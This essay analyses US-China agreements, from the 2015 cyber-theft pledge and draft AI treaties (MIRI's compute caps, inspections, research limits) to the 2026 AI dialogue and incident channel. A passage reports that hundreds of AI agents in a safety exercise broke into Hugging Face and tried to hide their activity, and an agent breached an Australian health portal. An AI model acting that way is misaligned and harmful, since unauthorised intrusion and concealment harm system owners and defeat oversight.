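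The United States then increased the pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage, the first such charges against foreign government personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and organisations responsible for serious cyberattacks. That summer his administration disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of about 21.5 million people, and officials privately blamed China. At the end of August the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals.

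Xi was due in Washington on 24 September for his first state visit. From 9 to 12 September Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party official in charge of the police and courts, led a delegation there to discuss hacking with the heads of American security agencies. Obama kept up the threat after Meng left. On 16 September he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

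On 25 September the two presidents announced a deal under which neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage (The White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2015). They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for disputes over those requests. The deal included no inspections, no reporting of data and no penalties. Obama said he might still impose sanctions if the hacking continued (Spetalnick and Martina, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, 2015).

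American officials already had wording to work from, because in January 2014, after the Snowden leaks, Obama had barred US intelligence agencies from collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. The 2015 promise made the same distinction between spying for commercial advantage and other spying, and Britain and the G20 adopted similar language within two months. A single sentence was enough because the agreement set no quantities and because Washington maintained that it already obeyed the rule.

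The promise did not cover spying on governments or armed forces, so the theft of the personnel records would not have broken it. Whether a theft broke the promise also depended on the hackers' motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. FireEye gives the example of navigation technology, which an intruder might steal for an army, a company or both.

### Whether the promise reduced hacking

FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 networks they had broken into since early 2013, of which 182 belonged to American organisations. Active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

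Two news articles interpreted the same figures differently. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that the Chinese government "appears to be abiding" by its pledge, while The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) concluded that the agreement had only a small effect. The timing favours The Diplomat's reading, because the decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Thirteen of the groups also broke into American, European or Japanese companies after the pledge.

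FireEye could see only the break-ins that its customers and investigations revealed. Victims also often discover a break-in long after it happens, so later discoveries could raise the counts, as the blog emptywheel (2016) pointed out. As a hypothetical example, if investigators found half of all break-ins within five months, half of the rest in the next five, and so on, a count made in June 2016 would include about 96% of the break-ins from June 2014 but only 13% of those from May 2016. At these rates, slow discovery would hardly affect the decline in 2014, but it could greatly exaggerate the decline after September 2015, which is the one that matters for judging the promise.

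FireEye had little commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking. It cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because each break-in took less work to respond to, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

American pressure is one plausible cause, since the decline began soon after the indictments of May 2014. But Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. At the end of 2015 he placed military hacking under a new Strategic Support Force. These reforms could have stopped officers from stealing for companies on the side even if the United States had done nothing. In that case, Xi would have promised something he already wanted to do.

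Hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye described the threat in 2016 as "less voluminous but more focused", and had seen one group replace its tools after a public report exposed them. FireEye's data cannot show how much of the decline came from fewer break-ins and how much from better concealment. An American official said in June 2016 that the government was not ready to say China was fully complying, according to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*.

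### Later accusations

In October 2017 the Trump administration and China said they would continue to observe the 2015 commitments. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, said China had gone well beyond what they allowed. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, as well as firms that manage other companies' computer systems. The department said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The deputy attorney general said the campaign violated China's 2015 promise.

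China denied the accusations, and no court has tested them because the defendants were never arrested. The United States was also in a trade war with China and had reasons to publicise Chinese misconduct, but Britain and other allies made similar accusations at the same time. The alleged role of the civilian service suggests that some of the hacking had moved from the army to people who were harder to catch.

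If fear of sanctions had helped restrain China, that restraint had weakened by 2018. Washington had already imposed tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports, so Beijing had less to gain by keeping the promise. The agreement also had no procedure for deciding whether China had broken it.

### What the two governments gave up

In both cases a summit helped produce the agreement. Officials knew the dates in advance, and neither government wanted its president to come away with nothing or with a public quarrel. Such meetings can create an opportunity for agreement without a sudden shock. But a summit is not always enough, since the one at Sunnylands produced an understanding on HFCs and none on hacking.

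Washington had strong reasons to want both deals. An HFC limit was expected to bring a large climate benefit, and American companies sold the substitutes. The hacking promise required no change in US behavior if, as Obama said, the United States did not steal secrets for its companies. The HFC deal gave Beijing money, time and a predictable export market. The hacking deal spared Xi sanctions around the time of a state visit, and he could interpret the promise narrowly or stop keeping it later.

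The HFC limit was much harder to negotiate, but it gave each side ways to check the other and reasons to continue. China would not discuss a detailed text until four years after it was proposed, and agreeing on the quantities took three more years. The hacking promise shows that a threat can produce an agreement quickly when the parties don't settle how to check compliance or what would give each side reason to continue.

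Neither deal required a government to give up a decisive military advantage. Refrigerants have little military value, and the hacking promise did not cover military espionage. By contrast, Wilkinson and colleagues describe both governments as hoping that advanced AI will give them a strategic advantage no rival could match.

This makes the Kigali bargain hard to copy. The United States could give China an extra decade because a Chinese refrigerant factory that stayed open until 2040 did not threaten American security. An AI limit that gave China extra years could let it catch up, which is what American controls on advanced chips are meant to prevent. If a limit instead froze both countries where they stood, Beijing would have to accept being permanently behind.

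## Draft agreements to limit advanced AI

The most detailed draft AI agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would impose such a freeze. It proposes fifteen articles and cites precedents for them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with present methods. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until researchers can build such systems safely, which might take decades.

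They acknowledge in their abstract that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. As of mid-2025, they write, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In its May 2026 summary, the institute replies that political will for many policies is absent "right up until it suddenly isn't." It suggests that a crisis, a near miss, public pressure or better-informed officials could change this. This is true of the policies people remember, but many other proposals never gain support.

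### What the MIRI draft prohibits

Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to permit activities that materially advance toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the drafters added a presumption. Any unauthorised AI development that breaks the agreement's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, the prohibition therefore depends on four numbers:

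| Limit | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | No further training of an existing model may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Larger runs need reporting and approval |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

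An H100 is a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. Their ceiling is lower than the amount used to train many existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. Companies could keep running these models but could not train new ones with as much compute.

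For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer must report its code, data and expected compute to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. Inspectors from either country could therefore stop a fairly modest project in the other. The rule would also cover some academic work, since sixteen H100s, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, can reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. The technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but either government can veto them.

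### Chips and research

Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find all its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would monitor them continuously, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the work operators had declared. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

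Undeclared chips are the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold, the agreement's main limit. At the same efficiency, a hidden cluster of 1,000, which inspectors might well miss, would reach it in about 12 days (16 × 731 ÷ 1,000).

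New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The concentration in Taiwan creates a diplomatic problem because Beijing claims the island. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

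Article VIII restricts research in four areas: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Governments could not fund, publish or teach banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. In the United States, a ban on publishing would invite a constitutional challenge. The government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled.

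The rules would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members, which would give China access to chips that American export controls now deny it. But the research limits cover advances in chip manufacturing, and transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both governments, so Washington could keep China from acquiring the machines to make advanced chips. In return, the United States would give up its lead in AI models, a loss the drafters acknowledge.

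### Inspections and the two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus.

The draft's main tool against secret sites is the challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. Any party may request one, but the council must approve it by consensus. This weakens the tool, because the United States and China could each block a search of its own territory. Once the council approves an inspection, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. That quota is larger than the one Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on, but it would not help against a government that blocked every request.

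These inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the default is reversed. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the country under suspicion has no vote.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of the MIRI draft's wording but has a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats without a veto, and a simple majority could order an inspection. This would make inspections much more credible, but it would let other countries outvote the United States and China on access to American and Chinese data centres. The MIRI draft avoids a dispute like the one over Baruch's veto proposal, but it gives up an assured right to inspect.

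The council also needs consensus to decide whether a country has broken the agreement, so in a dispute between the two founders, each would have to rely on its own intelligence. The draft therefore requires the technical body to give both governments everything it collects, and forbids either government from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

### Outsiders, force and withdrawal

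Scher and colleagues think a halt must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Members would almost never sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell those countries any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which includes many ordinary phone and computer chips. These restrictions would be a stronger incentive to join than the Kigali Amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-members. Countries outside the agreement could still rent computing power from monitored data centres.

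Article XII goes further and lets members act against a country, whether or not it has joined, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They may sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured action of this kind or treat it as a provocation. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It is doubtful at best that this right covers a strike against a training run, and a treaty cannot remove the rights of a country that never signed it.

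The drafters defend the article by arguing that an explicit threat deters better and that writing it down lets members limit its use. But every government that signed would be promising to tolerate an attack on its own soil if a rival's evidence was good enough. The drafters concede that an agreement could leave this threat implicit, so negotiators would lose less by dropping the article than by dropping the monitoring.

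The withdrawal clause uses the "extraordinary events" wording of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty but requires a year's notice instead of three months. During that year, the departing country must give up or disable its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to Article XII after it leaves. The drafters found no clear historical precedent for conditions this strict. A senator could object that the United States would have to dismantle much of its computing industry to leave.

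### The 2023 treaty and two outlines

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, uses the same ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Its fourteen articles, which Miotti wrote while working at Conjecture, an AI company in London, would ban the development, possession and use of any system trained with more compute than that. The ban would have covered GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had already released and which took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would disrupt users of old models less, because it would let companies keep running them.

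Miotti's treaty is weaker on enforcement. Countries would report their own large stocks of chips and promise to negotiate an inspection agency later. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action. The treaty does include closing clauses on ratification, entry into force and authentic languages, which none of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles covers. It requires ratification and has equally authentic texts in six languages, including Chinese. But it would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could bring it into force without the United States or China.

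Two other proposals are closer to outlines. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would require audits of models above a compute threshold and let a network of government AI safety institutes pause a project if the auditors found the risk unacceptable. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention in 2024. Under it, countries would first agree on broad aims, such as sharing the benefits of AI and reducing its global risks, and then negotiate detailed duties in separate protocols.

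| Proposal | Form | Scope | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Treaty language, with annexes unwritten | Training, chips and research | Fixed limits on compute and clusters | Continuous monitoring, sanctions, force as a last resort |
| Miotti | Treaty language | Development, possession and use of large models | A fixed compute limit, plus a ban on human-level AI | Self-reporting, with an agency to follow |
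| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Outline | Models above a compute threshold | Auditors find unacceptable risk | Safety institutes can order a pause |
| CIGI convention | Outline | Benefits and risks of AI generally | Left to protocols | Left to protocols |

The conditional treaty requires the least sacrifice at the start, because development continues until a model fails an audit. That should make it easier to sign. But it postpones the hardest decision until a company has an expensive and valuable model half built, and it depends on auditors recognising danger in time. Scher and colleagues prefer a fixed limit because they doubt that anyone can recognise it in time.

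### How a compute threshold ages

Governments care about what a model can do, and a compute threshold is only a rough guide to that. As researchers improve their methods, they can build an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP achieves what would have taken 10<sup>24</sup> × *g<sup>t</sup>* when the drafters chose the number:

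| Years after drafting | Threefold yearly improvement | Sixfold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, an unchanged limit would after two years permit what once needed nine times as much compute. At a sixfold yearly rate, it would permit what once needed 36 times as much. The sixfold rate is only an illustration, but progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

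The limit on unmonitored chips also becomes less effective over time. At first, sixteen H100s need two years to produce a model at the Strict Threshold. Two years later, they could produce an equally capable model in 81 days at threefold annual improvement, or in 20 days at sixfold. To restore the original two-year margin at the threefold rate, governments would have to start monitoring clusters of about two H100s, which some individuals can afford.

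This arithmetic is the best argument for the draft's unpopular limits on research. A research ban that worked would bring *g* close to one, and the thresholds would stop loosening. But the ban would begin only when the agreement took effect, and the thresholds have been loosening since the draft was published. At threefold improvement a year, the ceiling that MIRI proposed in November 2025 had loosened by a factor of about 2.7 by October 2026. The models that companies could keep running under the agreement have also become more capable. The drafters assumed, as of August 2025, that running existing models would not do much to advance AI research. If that stops being true, a cap on training alone would come too late, and inspectors would also have to monitor what people use the models for.

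An amendment clause allows the threshold to be lowered as methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP over two years to hold capability steady. The MIRI draft lets the technical body test newly trained models, which would show how fast efficiency was rising. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director-general can change the threshold immediately for 30 days. Efficiency gains at the same rate would loosen the limit by only about 9% in 30 days, so the procedure is fast enough.

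The change to the threshold lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either government can block approval. A government that benefits from the outdated, looser threshold can therefore restore it just by withholding consent.

Drafters could reverse this default by writing scheduled reductions into the text, as the Kigali Amendment does for HFCs. The ceiling might drop by two-thirds every year unless both governments agreed to stop it, so either one could keep the reductions going by refusing. If research slowed, however, the ceiling would fall further than necessary, and one government could block a correction. A schedule tied to measured efficiency would avoid that problem, though the two sides would probably argue over the measurements.

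Miotti's treaty has members review the ceiling in Geneva at least once a year, but it sets no voting rule for changing it. The treaty also counts FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a company could argue that little of its training counted. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

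Under the MIRI draft, changes to the main articles would take effect for every member as soon as the Executive Council agreed. By joining, smaller countries would accept whatever changes the United States and China later decided on, whereas they had a vote on amendments to the 1963 test ban. The US Senate would probably insist on voting on any major change.

### What Beijing has put on paper

China's published proposals concern institutions and cooperation more than limits. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries an equal voice. In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, the government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covers computing infrastructure, data, technical standards and help for poorer countries. Its proposed safety measures include risk testing, different rules for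 different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

The Chinese documents contain no treaty language restricting AI development, and no compute threshold, inspection rule or withdrawal clause. They overlap with the Western drafts mainly on testing and warning other countries, and differ most on membership. The MIRI draft gives control to two governments and denies chips to countries that don't join, whereas Beijing says AI governance should promote wide access to AI and take place mainly through the United Nations. A Chinese negotiator who accepted the MIRI structure would have to explain it to the developing countries that Beijing has courted.

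None of the four Western proposals had an author from a Chinese institution. The MIRI proposal's four authors all work at the institute, and Miotti wrote alone. Chinese and Western scientists have written shorter statements together. In March 2024, a group of them meeting in Beijing agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. To apply that principle, negotiators would still have to define improvement and decide how to check for it. The US and Chinese governments' own joint text, the 2024 affirmation of human control over nuclear weapons, is even shorter.

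### One agreement or several clauses

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, recommends preparing narrow, modular clauses instead of a comprehensive treaty. Negotiators could then use only the clause that suited the occasion. The partial test ban and the two Chernobyl treaties give this approach some support, since governments agreed on them when they could not agree on broader ones.

The case for a comprehensive agreement is that its parts depend on one another. Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. A fixed compute threshold, for example, becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A narrow agreement may also satisfy the demand for action without reducing the danger much, as the 1986 treaty on notification of nuclear accidents did for a time.

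How far a clause can stand alone depends on what it covers:

| Clause | Could it work alone? |
|---|---|
| A secure channel between AI and cybersecurity officials | Yes. It needs only contact points that both sides keep open |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Mostly. The two sides must count FLOP the same way, and some runs might go unreported |
| A register of chip clusters | Partly. It gives little assurance unless inspectors can look for undeclared clusters |
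| A cap on training | No. It needs chip monitoring and a way to lower the threshold |
| Limits on research | No. Developers could still advance by using more compute |

MIRI's own path to adoption begins with modest steps. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps. Scher and colleagues call this sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The book's draft likewise anticipates that separate treaties would cover different parts of its text.

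Both camps can therefore accept separate agreements, but they disagree about how much time is left. The book advises against taking small steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. If that is right, a notification agreement could use up a rare opportunity. But a government that refuses the whole package will not change its mind because time is short, and in that case a channel and a shared way of counting FLOP are better than nothing. The sensible course is to draft the full set of clauses with common definitions and write each so that negotiators can remove it without breaking the others, which the MIRI articles do not allow because they refer to one another too often.

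### Objections to drafts by outsiders

Governments may ignore texts that outsiders write. The drafts that succeeded in earlier cases mostly came from insiders, and Beijing must in any case prepare its own version. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* states at the start that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and it describes its numbers as guesses. A whole treaty from such a source is unlikely to enter negotiations unchanged.

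Parts of the MIRI draft have a better chance than the whole, particularly the technical parts that a foreign ministry could not write in a week, but the draft leaves these unfinished. In at least seven places it leaves details to an annex that nobody has written, including the precise definition of an AI chip, the list of chipmaking equipment and the procedure for destroying old chips. Officials would still have to do the slowest technical work during the crisis, so the draft is not quite the off-the-shelf framework that Chatham House wants. Engineers from both countries could start on the annexes without first agreeing whether a halt is desirable.

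Early drafting can also fix positions too soon. The HFC negotiators dealt with this in 2009 by putting most of their numbers in brackets. MIRI's drafters say their thresholds are open to revision, but negotiators can still anchor on a published number. Miotti proposed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2023, and Scher and colleagues proposed it again two years later. At threefold yearly improvement, the later ceiling permits about nine times as much capability as the earlier one did. Scher and colleagues base their figure on the abilities of models in mid-2025, so the match may be a coincidence of round numbers. Negotiators in a hurry could still copy 10<sup>24</sup> from either text without checking what it now allows.

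The last objection is that Beijing will see an American draft as an American plan. The MIRI articles treat the two governments as equals, with matching vetoes, inspectors and rights to information, but the accompanying advice does not. An appendix on what governments can do now directs many of its proposals to Washington. It recommends keeping advanced chipmaking in "a small group of countries" and making export controls flexible enough to keep up with new technology. A Chinese official could reasonably read these steps as containment followed by a freeze. Alternative clauses on chipmaking equipment, written with Chinese specialists and left in brackets, would give Beijing's foreign ministry more text it could use.

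## The United States and China in 2026: from the July incident to the Shenzhen summit

Before 2026 the American and Chinese governments had held one formal meeting on AI and made one notable joint statement about it. In September 2026, ten weeks after AI agents broke into an American company's systems, the two governments added a dialogue and agreed to set up an incident channel. By late November they had published no binding limit. It is too early to tell whether 2026 will resemble 1946, when nuclear talks produced no agreement, or the first half of 1963, when a hotline preceded a nuclear treaty.

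### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Diplomats and White House national security staff represented the United States, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement, and Biden left office without holding a second round of talks.

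The two countries made more progress on a narrower subject. On 16 November 2024, their presidents met in Lima during the annual summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, and affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither had announced any plan to give up that control, so the promise required little of them.

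Both steps came out of summits, and no AI accident preceded either of them.

### The July intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models. The agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters count of nearly 700 agents and reports that they tried to hide their activity. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

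The July incident was a milder shock than Chernobyl or COVID-19. It was closer to Three Mile Island, because it caused no reported deaths and both the company running the agents and the company they attacked were American. But the Australian breach crossed a border, and together the two incidents made it easy to picture an agent from the United States or China getting into the other's power grid or hospital computers, and the victim mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

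Some of the pressure for restraint came from inside the industry. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

The essay cannot have started the talks with China, because officials were already discussing them. On 7 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI dialogue expected within weeks. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026).

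### The September agreement

On 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to Washington, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They discussed trade and AI (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which had reached their eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

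Tariff negotiators had therefore taken over the AI talks from diplomats and security officials. They have the attention of both presidents, which the Geneva delegations could not count on. However, a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

Bessent spent that weekend's talks pressing for an incident channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Five days later the presidents had agreed to one. The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September, and Beijing published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and on AI they match almost phrase for phrase:

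| Point | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |

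The two deadlines differ by one word. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested that the American deadline referred to the presidents' November meeting at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) instead referred to the next round of the dialogue, in November.

The disagreement over the name matters because a treaty would have to define its subject. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wrote that Xi seemed to like his replacement. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said it attached importance to the American position. Scher and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has built, while the Trump administration applies its term to any AI. A ban on "superintelligence" would therefore mean very different things depending on whose definition the negotiators used.

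The two governments issued separate accounts and have published no signed agreement. The phrase "exchange views" describes a meeting and imposes no duty on either side. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

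Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* also reports that Bessent listed uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics.

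### What an incident channel needs

A line between two governments is useful only if officials on each side know when an incident has happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents.

The July intrusion shows how long it could take one government to explain an incident to the other. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not discover that they were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have given Beijing the right explanation for at least a week. A reporting rule could add to the delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the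 state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. China has required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules cover network security in general and might not apply to an AI model that escapes control inside a laboratory.

California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state television, that his state could try out arrangements while the federal government moves slowly. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but California's reporting rules could still give the federal government information to pass on.

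Next the governments have to decide which incidents to tell each other about. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent entering websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met Triolo's criterion but probably not Chan's. Under Chan's, the governments might not have used the channel for the incident that did most to make it seem necessary.

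A low threshold for reporting incidents could produce mostly irrelevant warnings. Suppose American companies record 500 cases a year of AI agents accessing systems they should not, and five of these matter to China. Reporting all 500 would mean about ten messages a week, 99% of them irrelevant, and each would reveal something about an American company's weaknesses. A high threshold would avoid this, but the warning would often arrive after the damage. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

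Those people would need technical knowledge, because the urgent question after an intrusion is whether somebody ordered it. Triolo suggests placing them in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. The obvious American candidate, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on AI chips, so Chinese officials may hesitate to tell it about a failure at one of their companies. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well each side protects the information it receives.

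Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She thinks word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. A channel is more useful for accidents than for attacks, since no government will announce its own attack. Governments could still use it to warn each other about criminals or to deny responsibility. The other side must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

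The AI channel does not appear to be working yet. In November Bessent said the two governments were still establishing it. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported only that they had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation unclear. That is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel.

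### Bessent's speech and the chip restrictions

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) gives the same account of his plans and reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation and careful management of differences.

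Of the subjects in the speech, testing before release could most easily lead to a limit. Bessent was offering only to compare methods, but if the two countries agreed on which tests a model must pass, they could later agree that a company may not release a model that fails. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, proposed on 24 November that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system (Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*).

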